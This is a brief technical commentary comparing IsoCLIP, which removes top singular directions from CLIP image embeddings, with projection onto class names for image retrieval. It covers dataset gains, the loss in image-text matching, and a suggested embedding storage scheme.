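The flat middle of the spectrum doesn't explain the choice very well, though. Magistri and colleagues describe sharp changes only in about the first and last 50 singular values, but the best setting on their tuning dataset removed the top 200 of 512 directions. The best setting for comparing texts with the same model removed only the top 10. IsoCLIP also improved SigLIP2 by 2.7 points. These results suggest that IsoCLIP works partly by discarding image content irrelevant to the labels, as the projection onto class names does.

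The two papers have 12 datasets and two CLIP models in common, although their baselines differ slightly. On these datasets, the class-name projection gained an average of 7.4 points with both models, while IsoCLIP gained 4.2 with the smaller and 6.2 with the larger. IsoCLIP doesn't need a list of class names, which could make it the better choice for images unlike those in ImageNet. Comparing both methods with just subtracting the mean image embedding would show how much of their benefit comes from removing the offset.

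IsoCLIP worsens image-text matching, so the directions it removes carry information that the original task uses. Magistri and colleagues recommend storing image embeddings from before the final linear map. A search engine can then apply the original map to them for text queries and the reduced one for image queries.
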